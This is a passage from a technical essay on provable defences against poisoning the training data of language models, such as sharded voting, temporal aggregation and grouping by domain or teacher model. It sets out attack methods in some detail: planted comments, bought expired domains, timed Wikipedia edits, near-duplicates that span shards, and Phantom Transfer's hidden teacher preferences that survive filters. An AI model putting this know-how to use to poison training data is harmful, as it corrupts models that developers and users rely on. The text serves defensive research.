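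In the extreme case, the attacker comments on every page that accepts comments. If this poisons 0.13% of the documents in a corpus, each shard must hold fewer than about 385 documents to guarantee that most shards stay clean. At 840 tokens per document, a shard of that size has enough text to train a model with about 16,000 parameters.

Even this limit is probably too generous. The 0.13% is a share of the pages crawled, and the filters also discard most pages without comments. *Olmo 3* kept 15.4% of its crawled pages after rule-based and language filtering, while about 11.6% of the pages with planted comments passed filters of the same kind. An attacker could therefore reach closer to 2% of the pages that pass, and each shard could hold only about 27 documents. But an attacker is unlikely to comment on every available page, because 3.4% of the 252.6 billion crawled documents *Olmo 3* started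 from is more than 8 billion.

Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily saturate the web text of a language with few speakers. The Armenian corpus described earlier has about 4.4 million documents. Splitting it into enough shards to certify against 2,500 poisoned documents would leave fewer than 900 documents in each shard.

Differential privacy has a similar problem. It guarantees that adding or removing any one training example has little effect on the trained model. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) points out that many near-copies of an example can still have a large combined effect. The guarantee for each document therefore becomes less useful as the number of documents one person can supply increases.

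### When one document changes several shards

Each poisoned document affects only one shard, as assumed so far, if the developer splits the raw documents first and processes each shard separately. In practice, developers usually clean the whole corpus together, so a single added document can change how documents in other shards are processed.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a typical procedure for removing near-duplicates. It uses MinHash to estimate how similar two documents are, measured as the share of their combined five-character sequences that appear in both. The procedure links any two documents that are at least 80% similar, groups documents connected by a chain of links into a cluster, and keeps one document from each cluster.

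Suppose two newspapers publish versions A and C of the same press release. Each version contains 1,000 distinct sequences, and 800 of these appear in both. Their similarity is 800/1,200, or 67%, so the procedure keeps both. Hashing sends A to shard 3 and C to shard 17.

An attacker now publishes a third version, B, that shares 900 sequences with A and 900 with C. Its similarity to each is 900/1,100, or 82%. The procedure links A to B and B to C, so all three form one cluster and only one of them can stay. If the developer keeps the most recent document in each cluster, as *Olmo 3* did, B stays and A and C are removed. B then goes to shard 8, so the attacker has changed three shards by adding one document.

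The 18-to-5 vote in the earlier example had a certified radius of six. If the developer ran this procedure before splitting the data, that radius would cover only two documents like B, because three of them could change nine shards. One document that linked ten separate pages this way could change eleven shards.

In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed that this kind of dependence can break a proven guarantee. They chose one image from CIFAR-10 and added 256 others that were each similar to it but not to one another. Removing the chosen image before deduplication changed whether the other 256 were kept. They then trained models with differential privacy on the deduplicated images. The privacy guarantee is stated as a number, with lower values meaning more privacy. Analysis of training alone gave a value of 1, but the true value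 for the whole system was at least 7.5.

Debenedetti and colleagues studied privacy, but a vote certificate can fail for the same reason, since its proof also assumes that changing one example leaves the others unchanged. An attacker who had to plant all 256 images would already have used 256 units of the poisoning budget. Clean pages that already resemble one another are a greater danger to a sharded defence, because the attacker can disturb them without using more of that budget. The researchers still recommend deduplication, since leaving duplicates in the data creates larger privacy risks.

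Other steps that use the whole corpus can connect shards too:

- **Quality rankings.** *Olmo 3* sorts web pages into 24 topics and divides each topic into 20 equal groups by quality score, so that better pages can appear more often in training. One new page with a top score can push another page across each of the 19 boundaries between groups. A quality filter with a fixed cut-off, trained on data the attacker cannot change, would not have this effect.
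- **Duplicate counts.** *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese corpus, gives each document it keeps a weight that depends on how many near-copies it had. A developer who uses these weights in training lets extra copies of a page change the influence of a document in another shard.
- **Tokenisers.** The usual method builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. When two pairs are almost tied, one document can decide which is merged first, and this changes how text in every shard is divided into tokens. *Olmo 3* avoids this by using a tokeniser derived from one of OpenAI's.
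- **Synthetic rewriting.** If a developer uses a model trained on the corpus to rewrite the corpus, one poisoned document could influence text in every shard. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary poison rarely spreads through synthetic data, but that attackers can make it do so.

One way to deal with these connections is to count them. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, define the sensitivity of a cleaning step as the largest number of other records that one changed record can alter, and include it in the privacy guarantee. The equivalent for a vote is to divide the certified radius by the largest number of shards that one document can change. This works if the number is two or three, but with a tokeniser one document could change every shard, which would leave no guarantee.

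Alternatively, a developer can remove the connections by taking the tokeniser and the quality filter from outside the corpus, splitting the documents, and then deduplicating within each shard. If the split uses the smallest hash of each document's word sequences, as described earlier, most near-copies will be in the same shard. Near-copies in different shards will survive, so the developer gives up some cleaning to keep the proof valid.

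### Filtering and grouping before the split

A defender needs a certificate only against the poisoned documents that remain after cleaning. If cleaning removes 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents, the defender needs 501 shards to certify against the remaining 250, instead of 5,001 for the full set. If there were 500,000 poisoned documents, cleaning would have to remove 99.95% of them to leave 250. Hu and colleagues make a similar point, that filters need to catch nearly all the poison because a small amount is enough for an attack to work.

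The result would also no longer be a full certificate, because the guarantee would hold only if the filter works as well as expected. A developer can measure how much of a known attack a filter removes, but cannot prove that it will remove the same share of an unseen attack.

Cleaning works well against simple copying. *Olmo 3* removed 67% of its filtered web documents as exact copies and then 23% of the rest as near-copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) explains that near-duplicate matching suits web pages that share a template and differ only in details such as names or dates. An attacker who posted the same page on 14 websites, each with its own header, would probably end up with one document in the corpus.

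Near-duplicate removal does much less against comments. Two otherwise unrelated 630-word pages that share a 38-word comment have about 3% of their five-word sequences in common, far below the 80% threshold. *Olmo 3* also removes repeated passages within documents, but only those of 500 bytes or more, and a comment of this length is about half that size. A lower limit would catch more comments but would also delete common quotations and legal notices.

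Rewording defeats grouping even when the poison fills the whole document, and a model can still learn from the reworded copies together. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten versions of a 100-token passage into the fine-tuning data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, then tested how well they could tell from the model's predictions whether it had trained on the passage.

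| Versions in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Four scattered replacements can change 20 of the passage's 96 five-token sequences. If the passage were a whole document, the original and altered versions would be only about 66% similar, so a filter with an 80% threshold would keep both. The model still memorised the passage almost as well as if all ten copies had been identical. Shilov and colleagues measured memorisation of text, not learning of a backdoor, but their experiment shows that a model can combine evidence from documents that deduplication treats as unrelated.

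The poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues used are even harder for a filter to group, because they differ in subject as well as wording. Filters that score each document separately have a related weakness. *TraceGuard* (2026), which studies pairs of images and captions, notes that poison works through the combined effect of many samples, which such filters judge one at a time. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that one fine-tuning attack survived 11 data-level defences, including paraphrasing every example, and that its strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number. Random sharding would not weaken an attack of that kind.

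Paraphrasing did work against some other attacks. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived with its trigger in 1.2% of the pages, while claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. If gibberish like Souly and colleagues' survived at the same rate, an attacker would need about 21,000 documents to have 250 left after rewriting. For brand claims, the attacker would need fewer than 400. Rewriting therefore removes most of the poison when it looks artificial, but much less when it reads like ordinary prose. It doesn't help if the developer also trains on the original pages.

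Some defences do not depend on the poison's wording. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments before extracting a page's text, giving less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and comparing successive copies of a page to flag newly added comments. Stripping comments would block poison posted in them, but it would also discard useful discussion and would not block poison on websites that the attacker owns.

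## Shards grouped by time, source or teacher model

Random sharding tends to spread an attacker's documents across many shards. If those documents share something the developer can observe, such as a website or a date, the developer can group documents by that feature and keep the attacker's in one shard. They can then corrupt only one of the estimates that go into the median, however many of them there are.

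### Poison from one domain or one day

Carlini and colleagues describe two attacks, each of which produces poisoned examples that have something in common. The first is to buy expired domains that a dataset links to and change their content. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million captioned images, and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time.

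The second attack targets the Wikipedia snapshots that developers train on. A snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was saved, including vandalism, which editors often undo within minutes. The snapshot software works through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will save a given article. Roughly a third of reversions take more than an hour. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimate that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, and for as many as 25.3% of articles in one other language. They made no edits, and Wikipedia's limits on suspicious accounts would probably reduce both numbers.

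Suppose 250 poisoned documents come from one domain and the developer uses 100 shards. Random sharding would put poisoned documents in about 92 of the shards. If the developer hashes the domain name instead of the document, all 250 go to the same shard. The proof behind the vote certificate still holds, but the certified radius is now measured in domains, so a radius of six covers six hostile domains with any number of pages each. Rewriting a domain's pages also counts as one change instead of two, because the old and new text belong to the same shard.

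If a domain costs about $10 a year, the $60 attack on LAION-400M buys six domains, which together supplied about 40,000 images. With 1,000 shards, random assignment would put some of those images in every shard, while grouping by domain would confine them to at most six.

*FLCert* (2022) uses the same idea in federated learning. One version assigns users to separate groups by hashing their IDs, trains a model on each group, and takes a majority vote.

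Grouping by domain works badly for Wikipedia because it would confine the poisoned edits to one shard but leave the other 99 models without Wikipedia text. Those edits do share a date, however, so the shards could be grouped by time instead.

### Temporal Aggregation

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measures an attack by time instead of by the number of documents. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted. The paper's defence, Temporal Aggregation, trains a new model every month on the latest b months of data and takes a vote among the newest k models.

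An attack that began τ months ago can have changed only the newest τ models. The prediction is certified if the leader still wins when all of these models' votes go to the runner-up. An attack that lasted τ months can have changed at most τ + b − 1 consecutive models, but it could have happened at any time, so the same test has to hold for every possible starting month.

Suppose 24 models, each trained on one month of data, vote 18 to 6. If the six dissenters are the oldest models, the answer is safe against an attack that began up to five months ago. Such an attack could reduce the lead to 13 to 11, and a sixth month could produce a tie. If the dissenters are the six newest models, the attacker gains nothing by changing their votes, so the answer is safe against an attack that began up to 11 months ago.

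Wang and Feizi tested the method on classifying 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 news categories. Using 24 models, each trained on one month of headlines, they certified a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that began 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted 6 to 9 months. HuffPost published about 2,700 headlines a month, so a six-month attack could have replaced about 16,000. With 24 shards, a certificate based on the number of changed documents could cover at most 12 changes.

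The defence reduced accuracy only slightly here. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.1% of the time, and one trained on the latest 12 months 53.2%, so older data did not help overall. But the effect varied widely by topic. With 12 months of data instead of one, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 25.6% on world news and rose from 52.3% to 62.3% on travel. Longer windows also weaken the certificate. At b = 12, a one-month attack reaches 12 of the 24 models, which is half the vote.

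A language model would probably lose more. An event from two months ago can appear in only two of 24 one-month shards, so the vote would normally exclude it. A patient attacker can also poison a majority of the shards by posting poison every month for 13 months.

### Which dates a developer can trust

The certificate assumes that attackers cannot set the dates on their documents, except by choosing when to publish. A date printed on a web page does not meet this assumption because the page's owner can enter any date. Wang and Feizi suggest that a developer who collects data continuously can use the date each document first appeared in the collection.

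Both of Carlini and colleagues' attacks can defeat grouping by time if the developer dates data carelessly. If the developer dates an image by the year its link entered the dataset, a buyer of expired domains can plant new images under old dates. If the developer dates a Wikipedia article by its creation, one day of edits can affect every period. An edit also removes the earlier text, which counts as tampering with old data under the certificate. The developer can avoid these problems by keeping its own copy of each version and dating it by when it arrived.

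When a developer downloads files from someone else's list of links, a cryptographic hash of each original file can show whether the content has changed. After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, the maintainers of six datasets released such hashes. But strict checking discards a lot of harmless data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Most of the online images that didn't match had probably just been resized or re-encoded.

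### What the theory gains by counting sources

Statisticians use the term "untrusted batches" for data that arrive in groups, some honest and some entirely under an attacker's control. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns from what millions of people type. No single user types enough to learn from, and some users may be malicious.

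*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) explains why the grouping helps. In a version of its example, a developer wants to know whether a word makes up none of the honest text or 1% of it. An attacker who controls 1% of the individual words can make the first case look exactly like the second, however much data the developer collects. If the attacker instead controls 1% of the sources, each of which supplies 10,000 words, the developer can easily tell the cases apart. In the first case 99% of the sources never use the word, while in the second almost every source uses it about 100 times.

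More generally, suppose a fraction α of the sources is corrupt and each source supplies m samples. Qiao and Valiant prove that the smallest achievable error in estimating a distribution is of order

η + α/√m,

where η is the largest distance between an honest source's distribution and the target. If the attacker corrupts individual samples instead, the error is of order η + α. At α = 1% and m = 10,000, grouping reduces the attacker's contribution from about 1% to 0.01%, ignoring constants. A large honest source gives an accurate picture of the distribution, so a corrupt source has to imitate the honest ones closely or it will stand out. Qiao and Valiant's method requires α below 1/900, while Jain and Orlitsky's tolerates up to 40% corrupt sources with a slightly larger error.

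In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) prove that a suitable method for training classifiers approaches the best possible error as each source supplies more data, provided that all honest sources draw from the same distribution and fewer than half the sources are corrupt. No method can do this if an attacker instead corrupts the same fraction of individual examples. Merging the sources before applying a robust method also fails, so a developer who shuffles all the sources together before sharding loses the guarantee.

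According to Konstantinov and colleagues, adding more sources of the same size need not help, because each source has to grow. Making one source much larger than the rest may not help either. In *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimate a mean from sources of unequal size. If 5 of 100 sources may be corrupt, their method treats each of the ten largest as if it were the size of the eleventh. They prove that this loss is unavoidable, even if some honest sources have unlimited data. For web text, this means a huge, reliable site cannot make up for doubts about the others, because the developer does not know which large sites to trust.

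### Honest shards that disagree

The η in Qiao and Valiant's formula, which measures how much honest sources differ, does not shrink with more data or more sources. If honest sources differ by 5%, the error stays around 5% even when the attacker's contribution is 0.01%.

Differences between sources also reduce the number of corrupt ones a system can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, study training in which each worker holds its own data. They prove that the breakdown point falls from 1/2 to

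1/(2 + B²),

where B describes how strongly the honest workers' gradients diverge as the average gradient grows. At B = 1 the limit is a third of the workers, and at B = 2 it is a sixth. Below the limit, the unavoidable error still grows. With 10 corrupt workers out of 100, raising B from 0 to 2 doubles the smallest error that they prove for any method. This result concerns training one model, so it does not apply directly to a vote, but a vote has a similar problem.

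Suppose 25 shard models answer a medical question. With random shards, every model has trained on some medical text, and the vote is 18 to 5, which gives a certified radius of six documents. With shards grouped by domain, perhaps only 11 models have trained on a good medical site. If the vote is 11 to 5 and the remaining votes are spread across other answers, the radius is two or three domains, depending on how ties are broken. The domain certificate is much better against 250 poisoned pages from one site but worse against five pages from five sites.

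The loss should be small when sources are small and numerous. LAION-400M draws on about 5.6 million domains, so each of 100 shards would contain about 56,000 of them and the shards would be much alike. A few very large sources cause most of the problems. In the Armenian corpus described earlier, one news site supplied 17% of the documents, more than three times the 5% that each of 20 equal shards should hold.

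Developers can also try to make the groups more alike. For federated learning, *CARVY-FL* (2026) proposes anticlustering, which puts dissimilar clients in the same group. Each malicious client still affects at most one group. Anticlustering websites would have the same problem as grouping pages by similarity, unless the grouping used only information the attacker cannot change.

### Attackers with many sources

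If a secret hash assigns domains to 100 shards, an attacker needs about 69 domains on average to reach half the shards, which would cost roughly $700 at $10 each. If flipping a shard takes 250 documents, each domain would have to host that many, or about 17,000 in all, which a program can write. An attacker who posts comments on other people's websites does not need to buy any domains.

It is also unclear what counts as one source. If each blog on a hosting platform counts separately, one person can open hundreds. If the whole platform counts as one source, thousands of unrelated writers end up in the same shard. Carlini and colleagues mention the related defence of trusting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. It has the same weakness, because an attacker with enough websites can satisfy the rule.

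A developer who knows which sources are riskier may do better by leaving them out. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, analyse samples that are each corrupted independently with a known probability. For an average of bounded values, the best achievable squared error is of order 1/N + t², where N is the number of samples whose corruption rate is at most t, and the developer chooses t. Ten thousand samples at a 1% rate give 0.0002. Including another million at a 20% rate would raise this to about 0.04. But developers seldom know these rates for websites, and one attacker's documents are not corrupted independently.

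### Poison from a teacher model

Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, called a teacher. If one teacher writes the answers for the whole dataset and someone has tampered with that teacher, random sharding puts poisoned answers in every shard.

Draganov and colleagues tested how well filters catch such poison in their Phantom Transfer attack. They instructed a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 ordinary requests concisely. They then deleted every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Most of the surviving examples look innocent, such as a temperature conversion and a definition of a software interface.

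The table shows how often GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on answers from Google's Gemma 3, named the target when asked for its favourite country, leader or religion. Models trained on clean data almost never did. The judge was a language model that was given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Filtered by the judge | Every answer paraphrased |
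|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples for any target. In a separate test on GPT-4.1 Mini, a classifier trained on real examples of the poison, which a real defender would not have, eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the preferences for the other three targets at 34% to 56%.

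Using a different base model for each shard would not be a reliable defence, because the preference passed from Gemma to GPT-4.1 and several other model families. Earlier attacks of this type had mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different families.

Grouping by teacher looks more promising because the attack depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned. In one comparison, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Suppose five teachers each write a fifth of a dataset and one is compromised. Random sharding makes about 20% of every shard poisoned. If the developer instead divides the data into 25 shards and puts each teacher's answers in a separate group of five, the poison is confined to five shards and the attacker gets at most five of the 25 votes. Nobody appears to have tested this against Phantom Transfer.

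The certificate is much smaller when measured in teachers, because a dataset rarely has many. A unanimous vote among three teachers' models tolerates one compromised teacher, but with only two teachers there is no protection.

### Agreement among several teachers

The one-teacher-per-source method of Narang and colleagues, described earlier, assumes that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour.

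Their base-relative rule compares each teacher with the pretrained model from which they all started. If every teacher raises the probability of a token, the rule applies the smallest increase. If every teacher lowers it, the rule applies the smallest decrease. If they disagree about the direction, the token keeps its original probability. (The rule then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.)

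Suppose the pretrained model gives a token a probability of 1%. One of two teachers has learned to give it 61%, while the other still gives it 1%. Averaging the teachers' probabilities would give 31%, which would preserve much of the planted behaviour. The base-relative rule gives 1% before rescaling.

One test resembled Phantom Transfer. Each of two sources taught the model to end its replies with a joke, and each also contained number lists from a model with a hidden preference for pandas or eagles. The student trained on the combined answers ended 86% of its replies with a joke, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the pretrained model's.

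In a more practical test, four teachers learned to identify what a user wanted from a short request, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The student identified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the pretrained model, and gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of its medical answers. These results held even when three of the four teachers were bad, in which case a median or majority vote would have matched the bad teachers. Training one model on all the data, or averaging the teachers' weights, preserved more of the bad advice.

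The base-relative rule can resist a majority of bad teachers because, like the lowest-probability rule described earlier, it lets a single teacher block a change. When the researchers required agreement from only three of the four teachers, they got 1 bad answer out of 80 with one bad teacher, 13 with two and 36 with three.

The medical test was also easier than real use would be, because the teachers all learned the useful task from the same examples, and those with the same role differed only in their random seeds. Teachers trained on independently collected data would probably agree less, so the rule would discard more of what they learned.

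Narang and colleagues warn that one actor posing as several sources can manufacture agreement. This can also happen without deception. If three vendors all use the same compromised model to generate their data, a developer who groups by vendor will see three sources agree. To avoid this, the developer would have to group by the model that generated the data, and may have no way to find out which model that was.
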